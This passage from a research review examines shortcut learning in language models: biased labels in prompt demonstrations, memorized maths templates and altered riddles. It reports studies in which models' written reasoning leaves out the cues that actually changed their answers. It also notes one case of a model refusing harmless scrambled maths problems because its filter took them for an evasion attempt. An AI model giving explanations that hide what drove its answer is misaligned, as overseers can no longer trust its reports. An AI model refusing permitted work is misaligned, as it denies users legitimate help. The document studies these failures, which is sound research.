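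The two versions differed on tasks with pairs of texts, such as natural language inference. The original GPT-3 tended to follow surface cues such as word overlap, which McCoy and colleagues had found earlier models using. The version trained to follow instructions tended to follow the intended rule. Si and colleagues suggest that its extra training may have included similar tasks. If so, a model is more likely to follow the intended rule when it has already learned the task in training, and the demonstrations only have to indicate which task to do.

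### The commonest label and the last one

Demonstrations can mislead a model even if nobody plants a trigger. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) separates preferences a model brings to the prompt from cues it picks up there. Much of the work on both goes back to *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), by Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, who found that models tend to repeat the most common label in the demonstrations and the one nearest the end of the prompt. Models also favor labels that are common words in their training text. If a prompt contains four reviews labeled negative, positive, positive and positive, in that order, the first two tendencies both favor "positive" for the next review.

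The survey also reports that the same demonstrations can give anything from nearly the best published accuracy to random guessing, depending on their order, and that a change as small as writing "Passage text" instead of "Passage: text" can make accuracy unstable. It also reports that replacing the label words with meaningless strings such as "@#$" lowers accuracy. A label like "positive" indicates that the task is about sentiment, but it also brings in whatever associations the model already has with the word.

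Zhao, Wallace and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration. The tester replaces the text to be classified with something empty, such as "N/A", and records the probability of each label. With two labels, an unbiased prompt should give each about 50%. If the model favors one label, the tester divides the model's label probabilities for real texts by the recorded ones, much as PriDe divides out a letter prior. This can correct a constant preference for one label, but it should do little against a trigger, because "N/A" doesn't contain the trigger and the recorded probabilities therefore don't include its effect.

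A recent medical study gives an extreme example of a shift toward one answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, tested MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, on 4,183 exam questions, with and without three demonstrations. The table shows how often each letter was correct and how often the model chose it:

| | A | B | C | D | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
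| Correct answers | 32.2% | 25.1% | 21.4% | 21.3% | – |
| Model, no demonstrations | 45.9% | 22.1% | 17.8% | 14.2% | 47.6% |
| Model, three demonstrations | 76.0% | 12.0% | 7.0% | 5.0% | 35.7% |

With demonstrations, the model scored only 3.5 points above the 32.2% it would have gotten by always answering A. It already favored A without demonstrations, and adding them made this preference much stronger. Step-by-step reasoning did not prevent the shift. The model chose A 68.4% of the time when the demonstrations included reasoning, compared with 52.3% when it reasoned without demonstrations.

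Sadanandan and Behzadan concluded that the model had picked up spurious patterns from the demonstrations. That may be right, but they don't report which letters were correct in the three demonstrations. If all three answers were A, or just the last one, the tendencies described above could explain the shift. If none was A, something else must have strengthened the model's existing preference. They also tried demonstrations with a balanced mix of letters but don't report the results, which could have helped settle this. The exact size of the shift is also uncertain. They report that a measure of position bias rose from 0.137 to 0.472, but applying their formula to the percentages in the table gives 0.069 and 0.219.

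### Explanations that leave out the cue

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested whether models mention a cue when they write out their reasoning. The prompts contained demonstrations in which the answer was always "(A)". On a new question, the models tended to write reasoning that justified (A) without mentioning the pattern. The experiment doesn't show whether the models were influenced by (A) being the most common label, the label of the last demonstration or part of a perfect pattern, because all three were true.

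Chua, Rees and colleagues, including Turpin, tested two other cues in demonstrations given to GPT-3.5 (*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, 2024). In one test, a black square appeared beside the correct option in every demonstration and beside a wrong option in the final question. GPT-3.5 chose that wrong option 52 percentage points more often than without the cue.

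The other cue is less artificial. The model had to judge whether a bet was worth making, given the odds and the possible winnings. In the demonstrations, the good bets had won and the bad ones had lost, so the outcome predicted the label. The final question broke this pattern, for example with a good bet that lost. The cue raised the rate of the wrong answer that matched the outcome by 34 points. Chua and colleagues read 1,040 explanations for answers that followed one of their cues, and none mentioned the squares or the outcomes of the earlier bets.

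The nearest thing to a repetition on newer models is an early 2025 study of the black squares. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, measured how often models switched to the marked option on MMLU questions where they had originally chosen a different one. All the models wrote out their reasoning first. A second model then judged whether each explanation admitted that the square had changed the answer. Some of the results are below, with the reasoning models marked:

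| | Switched to the marked option | Admitted it, among those switches |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 12.9% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 21.6% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.1% | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (reasoning) | 15.8% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.9% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15.2% | 1.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.5% | 3.1% |

Adding a neutral phrase to the prompt changed only 1% to 4% of answers, so the squares clearly had an effect. The reasoning models were not consistently less affected by them. They acknowledged the influence much more often, but in only about a third of cases at best. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) found higher rates with other cues. It inserted six kinds of hint into prompts for 12 open reasoning models, which acknowledged the hints that had changed their answers between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time.

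Following the squares may not always be a mistake. If a square marks the right answer to every earlier question, a reader could reasonably take it for an answer key. Some models treated it as one in their explanations. The Qwen reasoning model, for instance, wrote that its analysis suggested (A) but the format pointed to (C), and it went with the format. The test shows that the cue affected the answer, but some models may have followed it because they inferred that the user wanted them to. The bets don't have this problem, because a bet's outcome doesn't indicate what the user wants.

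### A case where the cue did not carry over

One recent thesis reports that injected cues don't carry over from demonstrations to new inputs. In *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, Mateos Salles (2026) tested how well Phi-3.5-vision, a small model that takes images and text, recognized what a photo showed. In the demonstrations, he added a patch to the photos of certain classes and an extra word to their captions. He then added the matching patch to new photos. If the model had learned to associate the patch with the class, accuracy should have risen, but it was usually lower than on new photos without a patch.

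This result shows only that the one model Mateos Salles tested did not learn to use a colored patch from a few examples, so it doesn't contradict the results for text. The cue in the new photos was visual, so there were no trigger words to match or copy. He suggests that the patches may have drawn the model's attention to color and distracted it from the rest of the photo. Cues did work in training. In another part of the thesis, he fine-tuned text models on data with injected words, and a single such word was enough to control their predictions.

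### Causes and remedies

Song and colleagues trace shortcuts in demonstrations to three causes. Training gives a model preferences for certain words and labels, the demonstrations may be skewed, and larger models may be more susceptible. One explanation they cite for the effect of size is that larger models are better at learning new links between inputs and labels from demonstrations. This is plausible, since a model that can learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples could learn an unfamiliar trigger in the same way.

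However, some of the evidence they cite about size comes from fine-tuned models, which learn the cue by changing their weights. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, for example, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) paired the word "honestly" with high ratings in one dataset and with stronger emotions in another, then reversed the pattern in the test. On the ratings dataset, Llama 2 13B lost 56 points on a measure of accuracy and the 7B version lost 4. On the emotions dataset, the 13B version lost 11 and the 7B version lost 32. Even these results don't show a consistent effect of size.

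The remedies in the survey include rebalancing the training data, disabling the parts of a model that respond to a cue, and masking suspicious words in the prompt. Retraining is expensive, and disabling parts of a model can also remove useful knowledge. Masking is simpler, but the tester has to know which words to mask. To find them, Tang and colleagues removed words from the prompt one at a time and measured how much the model's answers changed. The triggers were especially influential, so this method could help a tester find a cue that nobody planted.

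A tester can also make the intended rule clearer. Si and colleagues tried four ways of doing this on their ambiguous prompts. The table gives the share of test texts that the models labeled by the intended rule when the two rules disagreed. It leaves out the sentiment tasks, where both models already followed that rule.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3 trained to follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous demonstrations only | 39.5% | 59.1% |
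| Meaningful label words instead of 1 and 0 | 51.4% | 66.2% |
| An instruction that states the rule | 41.1% | 71.3% |
| An explanation after each demonstration | 53.9% | 66.0% |
| Some demonstrations that rule out the other rule | 52.4% | 68.5% |

All four helped, but none solved the problem. Even with an explicit instruction, the better model followed the other rule on more than a quarter of the texts. A strong preference was hard to change in either direction. The instruction-tuned model kept sorting reviews by sentiment when it was supposed to sort them by punctuation, despite instructions and demonstrations that ruled sentiment out.

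Chua and colleagues instead trained GPT-3.5 to ignore misleading cues. They had the model answer questions normally, added a user's suggestion of a random answer to the same questions, and fine-tuned the model to give its original reasoning anyway. The training did not include black squares or bets, but the effect of the squares fell from 52 to 21 points. Some of this drop came from the extra training alone, because the effect also fell to 34 points in a control model trained on the same kind of reasoning without the suggestions. The effect of past bets fell only from 34 to 25 points, compared with 33 for the control. The training had almost no effect on how often the model switched its choice of the better of two responses when their order was reversed. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because reversing the order adds no text for the model to learn to ignore.

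## Remembered solutions in mathematics problems

The cues discussed so far were in the prompt, in either the options or the demonstrations. A problem's resemblance to one in the training data can also serve as a cue. In template memorization, a model recognizes a type of problem and writes out the usual solution without checking that it fits, as a student who has practiced on many old exams might. Researchers look for this with variants, which are versions of a known problem with different surface details, different numbers or a different condition.

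Models often score lower on variants, but that alone doesn't prove that they memorized anything. A lower score has three possible causes:

1. The model memorized the original problem, and its old score was too high.
2. The model knows a solution pattern and applies it where it no longer fits.
3. The variant is harder than the original.

Only the first two involve a shortcut.

### One problem, four changes

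Take an invented school problem:

> Ben buys 4 packs of 6 pencils and gives 5 pencils to his sister. How many pencils does he have left?

The answer is 4 × 6 − 5 = 19. A tester could change the problem in these ways:

| Change | New version | Right answer | Revealing wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Lena buys 4 boxes of 6 candles and gives 5 candles to her brother | 19 | – |
| Numbers | Ben buys 7 packs of 8 and gives away 9 | 47 | 19 |
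| Irrelevant clause | Three of the pencils are shorter than the others | 19 | 16 |
| Changed condition | Ben gives his sister 5 pencils from each pack | 4 | 19 |

Changing the names in a problem reveals memorization only if the model depends on the exact wording. A model that still recognizes the problem and recalls the original answer, 19, will be right. When the numbers change, an answer of 19 almost certainly comes from memory, but other wrong answers are harder to interpret. If Ben buys 37 packs of 48 pencils and gives away 59, a model might set up the calculation correctly and still multiply incorrectly.

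A model that answers 16 after the irrelevant clause is added has subtracted a number only because it appeared in the problem. If Ben gives away 5 pencils from each pack, an answer of 19 means the model used the old method or misread the new condition. The wrong answers are therefore more informative than the drop in the score, but most studies report only the drop.

### New names and numbers

The best-known study of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, and turned them into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 variants. The 25 models they tested generally scored lower on the variants than on the originals, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

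Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of these models, all open and none with more than 27 billion parameters. Nineteen scored lower on the variants, and scores fell by an average of 5.3 points across all 20. The researchers wanted to know whether such drops could be due to chance.

The 5,000 variants make the results look more certain than they are. There are only 100 originals to compare them with, and a model tends to get all the versions of a problem right or all of them wrong, as Gemma 2 27B did on 56 of the 100 problems. Its answers to 50 variants of one problem therefore provide much less evidence than answers to 50 unrelated problems would.

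To allow for this, Długosz and colleagues used a mixed model, a statistical model that gives every problem its own level of difficulty:

> log odds of a correct answer = overall level + ease of this problem + effect of being a variant

The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so an accuracy of 75% means odds of 3. The last term measures how much worse a language model does on variants of a problem than on the original.

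They then checked how much this estimate depends on the choice of problems. They drew 100 problems at random from the 100, allowing repeats, estimated the effect again, and did this 2,000 times. If a model really does worse on variants, nearly all of these runs should show a drop. Gemma 2 9B scored 69.0% on the originals and 61.1% on the variants, and about 24 of its 2,000 runs showed no drop. The p-value is twice that share, or 0.024, which is below the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

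Eight of the 20 models had a statistically significant drop. But in 20 tests, about one should pass this threshold by chance even if no model has a real drop. After a standard correction for the number of tests, the drop remained significant only for phi-2, a small Microsoft model that fell from 60.0% to 39.7%.

The researchers also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. They measured this by adding the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem. Ben's original problem gets log 4 + log 6 + log 5 = 2.1, and the version with 37, 48 and 59 gets 5.0. They then added this measure to the mixed model to compare originals and variants as if their numbers were equally large.

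The table shows the eight models with significant drops. An odds ratio of 0.5 means that the odds of a correct answer are half as high on a variant as on the original problem, and a ratio of 1 means no effect.

| | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, allowing for number size | Still significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
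| Gemma 2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Gemma 7B (instruction-tuned) | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral 7B (instruction-tuned) | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

Długosz and colleagues conclude that larger numbers account for half of the significant cases. This is convincing for Phi-3.5-mini, where much of the effect disappeared. For Gemma 2B, the odds ratio rose only from 0.42 to 0.49, and the result lost significance mainly because it was already close to the threshold.

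They are right that these results can't support a general claim about whether language models reason. But a drop that isn't significant may still be real, because 100 originals are too few to detect a small drop reliably. There were also eight significant results, when chance alone would produce about one. These models probably did score a few points lower on the variants, but the reason is less clear, since the 100 originals may have been slightly easier.

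To look for causes, the researchers rewrote the eight demonstrations in the prompt. When these showed short Python programs and a computer ran the model's code, phi-2 no longer did significantly worse on variants. They infer that phi-2 is bad at arithmetic with larger numbers. However, in the simpler of two code formats, its score rose by 27 points on the variants and by only 3 on the originals. The numbers in the originals are only somewhat smaller, so weak arithmetic should have hurt phi-2 there too. Perhaps it remembered the calculations in the originals. The comparison is imperfect because phi-2 left many questions blank under the original prompt.

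For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, the drop was significant only with the original demonstrations, and number size had no clear effect under that prompt, so the researchers found no explanation other than patterns learned in training. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Gemma 2 9B still lost 5.5 points with one set of reworded demonstrations, which was just short of significant.

### Irrelevant details

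Długosz and colleagues re-evaluated only the effect of new names and numbers. They did not test adding a clause that seems relevant but does not affect the answer, which caused the largest drops in *GSM-Symbolic*, of up to 65%.

Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, tested whether the extra text itself misleads models or the numbers in it do. They added unrelated sentences to GSM8K problems. In a problem about the profit from renovating a house, for example, they added "He keeps running to exercise" or "He runs 60 meters each sprint". They began with one sentence and went up to twice as many as the problem itself had:

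| | Original | One sentence, no numbers | Most sentences, no numbers | One sentence with numbers | Most sentences with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.4% | 97.0% | 96.7% | 95.7% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 96.1% | 95.2% | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 94.1% | 94.0% | 90.2% | 84.5% | 67.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63.5% | 55.4% | 39.6% | 47.5% | 12.0% |

Added sentences with numbers hurt performance much more than those without, as one would expect if the smaller models tend to use every number in a story. Some of the loss may come from the test itself, though, because the sentences with numbers were chosen at random from other GSM8K problems. A sentence like "She gives half of them away" could change the problem's meaning, or at least make it unclear. Sun and colleagues inspected the sentences without numbers in detail but don't describe a similar check for those with numbers.

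A newer study did check. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, returned to the 100 original problems behind *GSM-Symbolic*. A language model wrote altered versions at five levels of severity, and automatic checks rejected about a fifth of them. For irrelevant sentences, the checks included whether the added text really was irrelevant. The table compares accuracy on the unaltered problems with accuracy after two kinds of change, giving more weight to the problems whose text changed most:

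| | Unaltered | Paraphrased | Irrelevant sentences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 92% | 95% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89% | 87% | 68% |
| phi4-mini | 72% | 69% | 73% |

Paraphrasing made little difference to any of the models, and irrelevant sentences hurt only GPT-4o mini. Even phi4-mini, a small open model, had no large drop in accuracy, so irrelevant details don't cause one in all language models. This doesn't refute the older result, because *GSM-Symbolic* tested other models and used clauses that seemed relevant to the problems.

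### Changes that defeat the old method

*MATH-Perturb* (2025), by Huang, Guo and colleagues, alters the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, in two ways. A simple change leaves the original method working, as adding irrelevant sentences does. A hard change makes that method fail. If a problem involves buying 4 packs of pencils, a simple change might be buying 7 packs instead, and a hard change might be giving away 5 pencils from each pack.

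Comparing the two new versions of a problem tests template memorization better than comparing one of them with the original, because a model is unlikely to have memorized the answer to either new version. But, as Sun and colleagues note, the hard changes also make the problems somewhat more complex. A lower score on them could come from using the old method or from the extra difficulty. Counting how often a model gives the answer that the old method produces would help tell these causes apart.

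O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MATHEMAGIC*, made this kind of count for arithmetic. They took calculations from GSM8K solutions and changed the rules. In one version "+" means "×", so that 123 + 10 equals 1,230. In others, two digits trade places or every result goes up by a constant. Ordinary arithmetic still gives the right answer to about 20% of the questions by coincidence. The models saw either worked examples of the new rule, a description of it, or both:

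| | 8 examples | 512 examples | Description only | Description and 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.3% | 87.2% | 83.7% | 96.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.3% | 47.2% | 71.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 40.8% | 51.1% | 81.7% | 81.8% |

The researchers sorted Qwen2.5 72B's errors into answers from ordinary arithmetic and failed attempts at the new rule. With more examples, the model gave fewer ordinary arithmetic answers on most tasks but made more failed attempts. So both remembered arithmetic and the difficulty of the new rule lowered its score, which accuracy alone would not have shown. On some tasks, such as swapping or reversing digits, it often used ordinary arithmetic even after 512 examples.

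A model may give these answers because it can't work out the new rule and ordinary arithmetic is a sensible guess, rather than because memory overrode a rule it had understood. But training on more mathematics seems to strengthen the habit of using ordinary arithmetic. With 64 examples, the general version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 34.7%, while the version with extra mathematical training scored 20.4%, about what ordinary arithmetic would score.

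A changed condition can also leave a problem without a sensible answer. If Ben has 24 pencils and gives 30 to his sister, the usual subtraction gives −6. Golsefid included problems with impossible premises, and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini recognized only 7% to 8% of them, while Phi4-mini recognized 47%. All four models recognized 92% to 95% of problems with missing information, so the instruction to return a number does not alone explain their failures on impossible premises.

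This fits template memorization, since the familiar steps still produce a number when the premise is impossible but not when a quantity is missing. However, the models may have accepted the impossible premise as part of a made-up story. Riddles with a changed condition are a clearer test, because the model can mistakenly repeat the well-known answer to the original riddle.

### Scrambled competition problems

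Newer models score so high on school problems that researchers have moved on to competition problems. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American high school competition, and disguised the text in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. For example, they reversed the order of the words, mixed two problems together letter by letter, or wrote the text up and down the columns of a grid. Where a disguise needed decoding, they explained the rule in the prompt.

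| | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Claude's drop has a different cause from the drops of the two open models, Qwen3 and Nemotron. Claude refused most of the prompts that required manipulating symbols, so its 52% is not evidence of weak mathematical reasoning. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules.

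The other drops are poor evidence of memorization too. A model that had memorized an AIME problem could decode the text and then recall the answer, while a model that had never seen the problem could fail to decode the text. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but only 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The problems were the same, so the difference must come from decoding. The researchers also counted an answer as wrong if it reached the 32,000-token limit, which penalizes a model for decoding slowly.

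We learn more from the mildest disguises, because they need little or no decoding. In one, the researchers put "not not" before numbers and adjectives, so that "the least prime number" became "the not not least not not prime not not number". All the models handled such changes relatively well, which suggests that they did not depend on the exact wording.

Scores can fall even when the problem is unchanged. In a separate experiment, Golikov and colleagues put several ordinary problems in one prompt and graded only the last one. The open models they tested, which had 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on a problem when others came before it. This is another reason for caution about tests that add irrelevant sentences, since the longer prompt may cause some of the drop in scores.

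Strong models still fail on some simple rewrites of problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from olympiad-style problems. GPT-5.2 solved one problem in 100% of its attempts, but in only 60% after the researchers reworded it without changing its meaning. On another problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 60% to 30% when they added harmless typos. The researchers present these cases to illustrate what their rewrites can do, so the figures don't show how common such failures are.

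### Looking for memory directly

In all these tests, researchers infer memory from what happens when a problem changes. Sun and colleagues tested for it more directly by deleting the last sentence of each GSM8K problem, which usually contains the question. The 13 models still gave the original answer at rates ranging from 20.2% for Gemma 2 2B to 36.6% for GPT-4o. When the models answered correctly, their reasoning was also the same as when the question was present. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models may have remembered the problems or very similar ones.

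Models that solve a problem with its question removed may remember the solution, but many school problems make the missing question obvious. If Ben buys 4 packs of 6 pencils and gives 5 away, most people would guess that the question is how many he has left. A model that guessed the same could work out the answer, 19, without having seen the problem before. The study doesn't report how often people can guess the answer, or how models do on newly written problems with the question removed. Without such a comparison, we can't tell how much of the 20% to 37% comes from memory.

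Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, compared a model's reasoning with its training text. They used OLMo 2 13B because its training text is public and searchable. For any token in its reasoning, their method works like this:

1. List the 20 tokens that the model considered most likely at that point.
2. Count how often each of them follows the immediately preceding words in the training text.
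3. Calculate the rank correlation between the model's probabilities and these counts.

A correlation near 1 means the model's preferences closely follow the common phrases in its training text. Li and colleagues calculated two more scores in a similar way. One is based on how often each token appears in the training text together with important words from the question, and the other uses important words from the model's earlier output.

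In one case, the model had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appeared in a list, and wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The score was 0.81 for the preceding words, 0.24 for the earlier output and 0.03 for the question. "Appearing 5" is common in the training text, so the model may have completed the phrase instead of counting.

On GSM8K problems, the preceding words had the highest of the three scores for 67% of the wrong tokens. One of the three scores is always the highest, and each would be highest about a third of the time by chance, so this doesn't mean that memory caused 67% of the errors. A high score isn't a sign of error either, since correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones on ordinary problems.

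The pattern reversed when the researchers made the tasks less familiar, for example by using larger numbers, decimals or binary, and incorrect steps then had the higher scores. This suggests that common phrases help a model with familiar problems and mislead it on unfamiliar ones. The model's accuracy on the word problems also fell from 82.0% to 25.6%, but much of that drop could come from harder arithmetic.

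The scores can help locate mistakes. In faulty steps on the word problems, the token with the highest score was a wrong one 45.5% of the time, compared with 15.8% for a token chosen at random. But a random token is an easy baseline to beat. If most of the wrong tokens are numbers, picking any number in the step would also do better than chance. The method detects common phrases and word associations, so it can't show whether the model has remembered the solution to a whole problem.

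Štefánik and colleagues are looking for signs inside the model instead. In their competition, entrants predict whether a model that has solved a problem will also solve its variants. For this they are writing templates for olympiad-level problems, each with a short program that calculates the answer from the numbers. Half of the problems are previously unpublished, so the models are less likely to have seen them in training. In early trials on an 8-billion-parameter model, a simple classifier that read the model's hidden states was right up to 58% of the time, and one that used signs of the model's confidence was right up to 69%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

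## Familiar riddles and sentence patterns that trigger the wrong answer

When a model fails a rewritten mathematics problem, it is often unclear whether it remembered the original or just found the new version harder. An altered riddle can separate these causes. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. If the riddle is changed so that he rides out on Monday, there is nothing to explain, since Monday is the day after Sunday. A model that still answers that the horse is called Monday almost certainly got the horse from the original riddle, because nothing in the new one suggests it.

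An answer like this is more informative than a drop in accuracy. The altered riddle is easier than the original, so added difficulty can't explain the mistake.

A good test also checks that the model can handle the easy version when it doesn't look familiar. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed 97 well-known puzzles to make them trivial. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. The chameleons can never all end up the same color, because two colors can only disappear together if the difference between their numbers reaches 0. Each meeting changes that difference by 0 or 3, and the differences start at 2, 2 and 4, which aren't multiples of 3, so none can reach 0. Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15, so the purple and yellow chameleons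 can pair off and all turn maroon.

Models did well on the original puzzles but poorly on the trivial ones, where they often reused steps from the harder solution. The researchers then retold 64 of the trivial puzzles in new settings. The chameleons, for instance, became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. Every model did better on the retold puzzles, so the resemblance to a famous puzzle must have caused at least some of the failures.

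### Thirty riddles without their tricks

The most complete study of this kind is *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the literal answer became correct. "Has keys but can't open locks", which describes a piano, became "Has keys and can open locks", which describes a locksmith. They gave all 60 riddles to nine models ten times each and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also had 100 adults answer three original and three altered riddles each, on paper with no time limit.

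The models averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while people scored 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered ones. The grading was lenient and accepted any answer on a list of logically valid alternatives. For the altered cowboy riddle, the list included the answer that the horse was called Sunday and left on a Monday.

Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% relied on a trick, such as wordplay or an unusual reading. This is consistent with the models treating the questions as riddles because they looked like riddles. The grader recorded whether an answer used a trick but not whether it was the original riddle's trick, so the figure may include answers in which a model reacted to the question's form by inventing a new trick, without recalling a particular answer.

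To look for recall itself, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of the words of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The table shows how many of the 30 riddles each model completed almost exactly, along with its accuracy:

| | Completed almost exactly | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
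| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Apart from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the models that knew more of the riddles did worse on the altered versions. The same pattern held for individual riddles, after adjusting for model ability and riddle difficulty. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of answering correctly were 43% higher on the original and 24% lower on the altered version. This is the study's best evidence that the models relied on recall, because greater ability should have raised both odds.

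Memorizing a riddle doesn't have to lead to the wrong answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but usually gave the literal answer when the trick was removed. Fascendini and colleagues write that no model used extended reasoning, but they explicitly turned it off only for Qwen and left the other models on their default settings. Gemini's Pro models normally reason by default, which may have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro. If so, it helped Gemini 2.5 Pro much less, as that model scored 47.0%.

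The human scores show that the altered riddles are easy for a person who takes them literally, but they don't measure how well people resist an answer they have memorized. Most of the participants evidently didn't know the riddles, and the researchers excluded the eight answers from people who did. Someone who has told the cowboy riddle many times might also say "the horse" before noticing the word "Monday".

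### Conditions that models notice and then override

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) presents 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and reports that leading models solved the unaltered puzzles almost perfectly. On the variants, o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46.3% and GPT-4o 29.5%. A prompt that forbade memorized solutions and unstated assumptions raised the scores of five small open models by 5 to 10 points.

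In one variant, a condemned man must choose between a room with raging fires, a room with armed shooters and a room with lions that haven't eaten in three days. In the original riddle it is three years, so the lions are dead. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all chose the lions, explaining that after three days without food they would be dead or too weak to hurt anyone. That is false, and the models very likely carried it over from the original riddle.

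The explanations are better evidence than the scores, because some of the answer keys are questionable. In the condemned man puzzle, the expected answer is the first room, because its fires are in a fireplace. In another variant, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without getting any fur wet, and the expected answer is that the dog is bald. These puzzles replace one trick with another, so a model can answer wrongly without relying on memory. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues write that people do much better on the variants, but they report no human scores.

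A model might give the old answer because it overlooked the change. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out with 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. One puzzle alters the rabbit problem used to introduce the Fibonacci sequence, in which each pair produces another pair every month. The first pair is now "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model rejected this answer as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and calculated the usual sequence.

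The researchers had a second model read the first 15 paragraphs of each response and judge whether it had understood the conditions. They then calculated accuracy for only the responses that had. If a model understands the conditions in 12 of 16 attempts and answers 6 of those correctly, it scores 50%. These are some of the results on the puzzles, with and without extended reasoning:

| | Understood, without reasoning | Understood, with reasoning | Correct if understood, without reasoning | Correct if understood, with reasoning |
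|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.2% | 96.3% | 74.3% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.2% | 97.4% | 74.2% | 38.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 80.0% | 97.3% | 66.2% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.3% | 79.7% | 80.0% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.1% | 94.1% | 70.1% | 69.4% |

With reasoning, Qwen3-32B understood the conditions 96% of the time but still gave a wrong answer in more than 60% of those cases, so overlooking the change can't explain those errors. The comparison between results with and without reasoning is less certain. The first 15 paragraphs of a short response may be the whole response, and a judge who sees a correct answer will probably conclude that the model understood, which would inflate the non-reasoning scores. But Qwen3-32B's ordinary accuracy, which doesn't depend on the judge, also fell from 67.7% to 37.2% with reasoning. The 80 puzzles are based on only ten different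 ideas, so a few ideas that the model always gets wrong could account for much of the drop.

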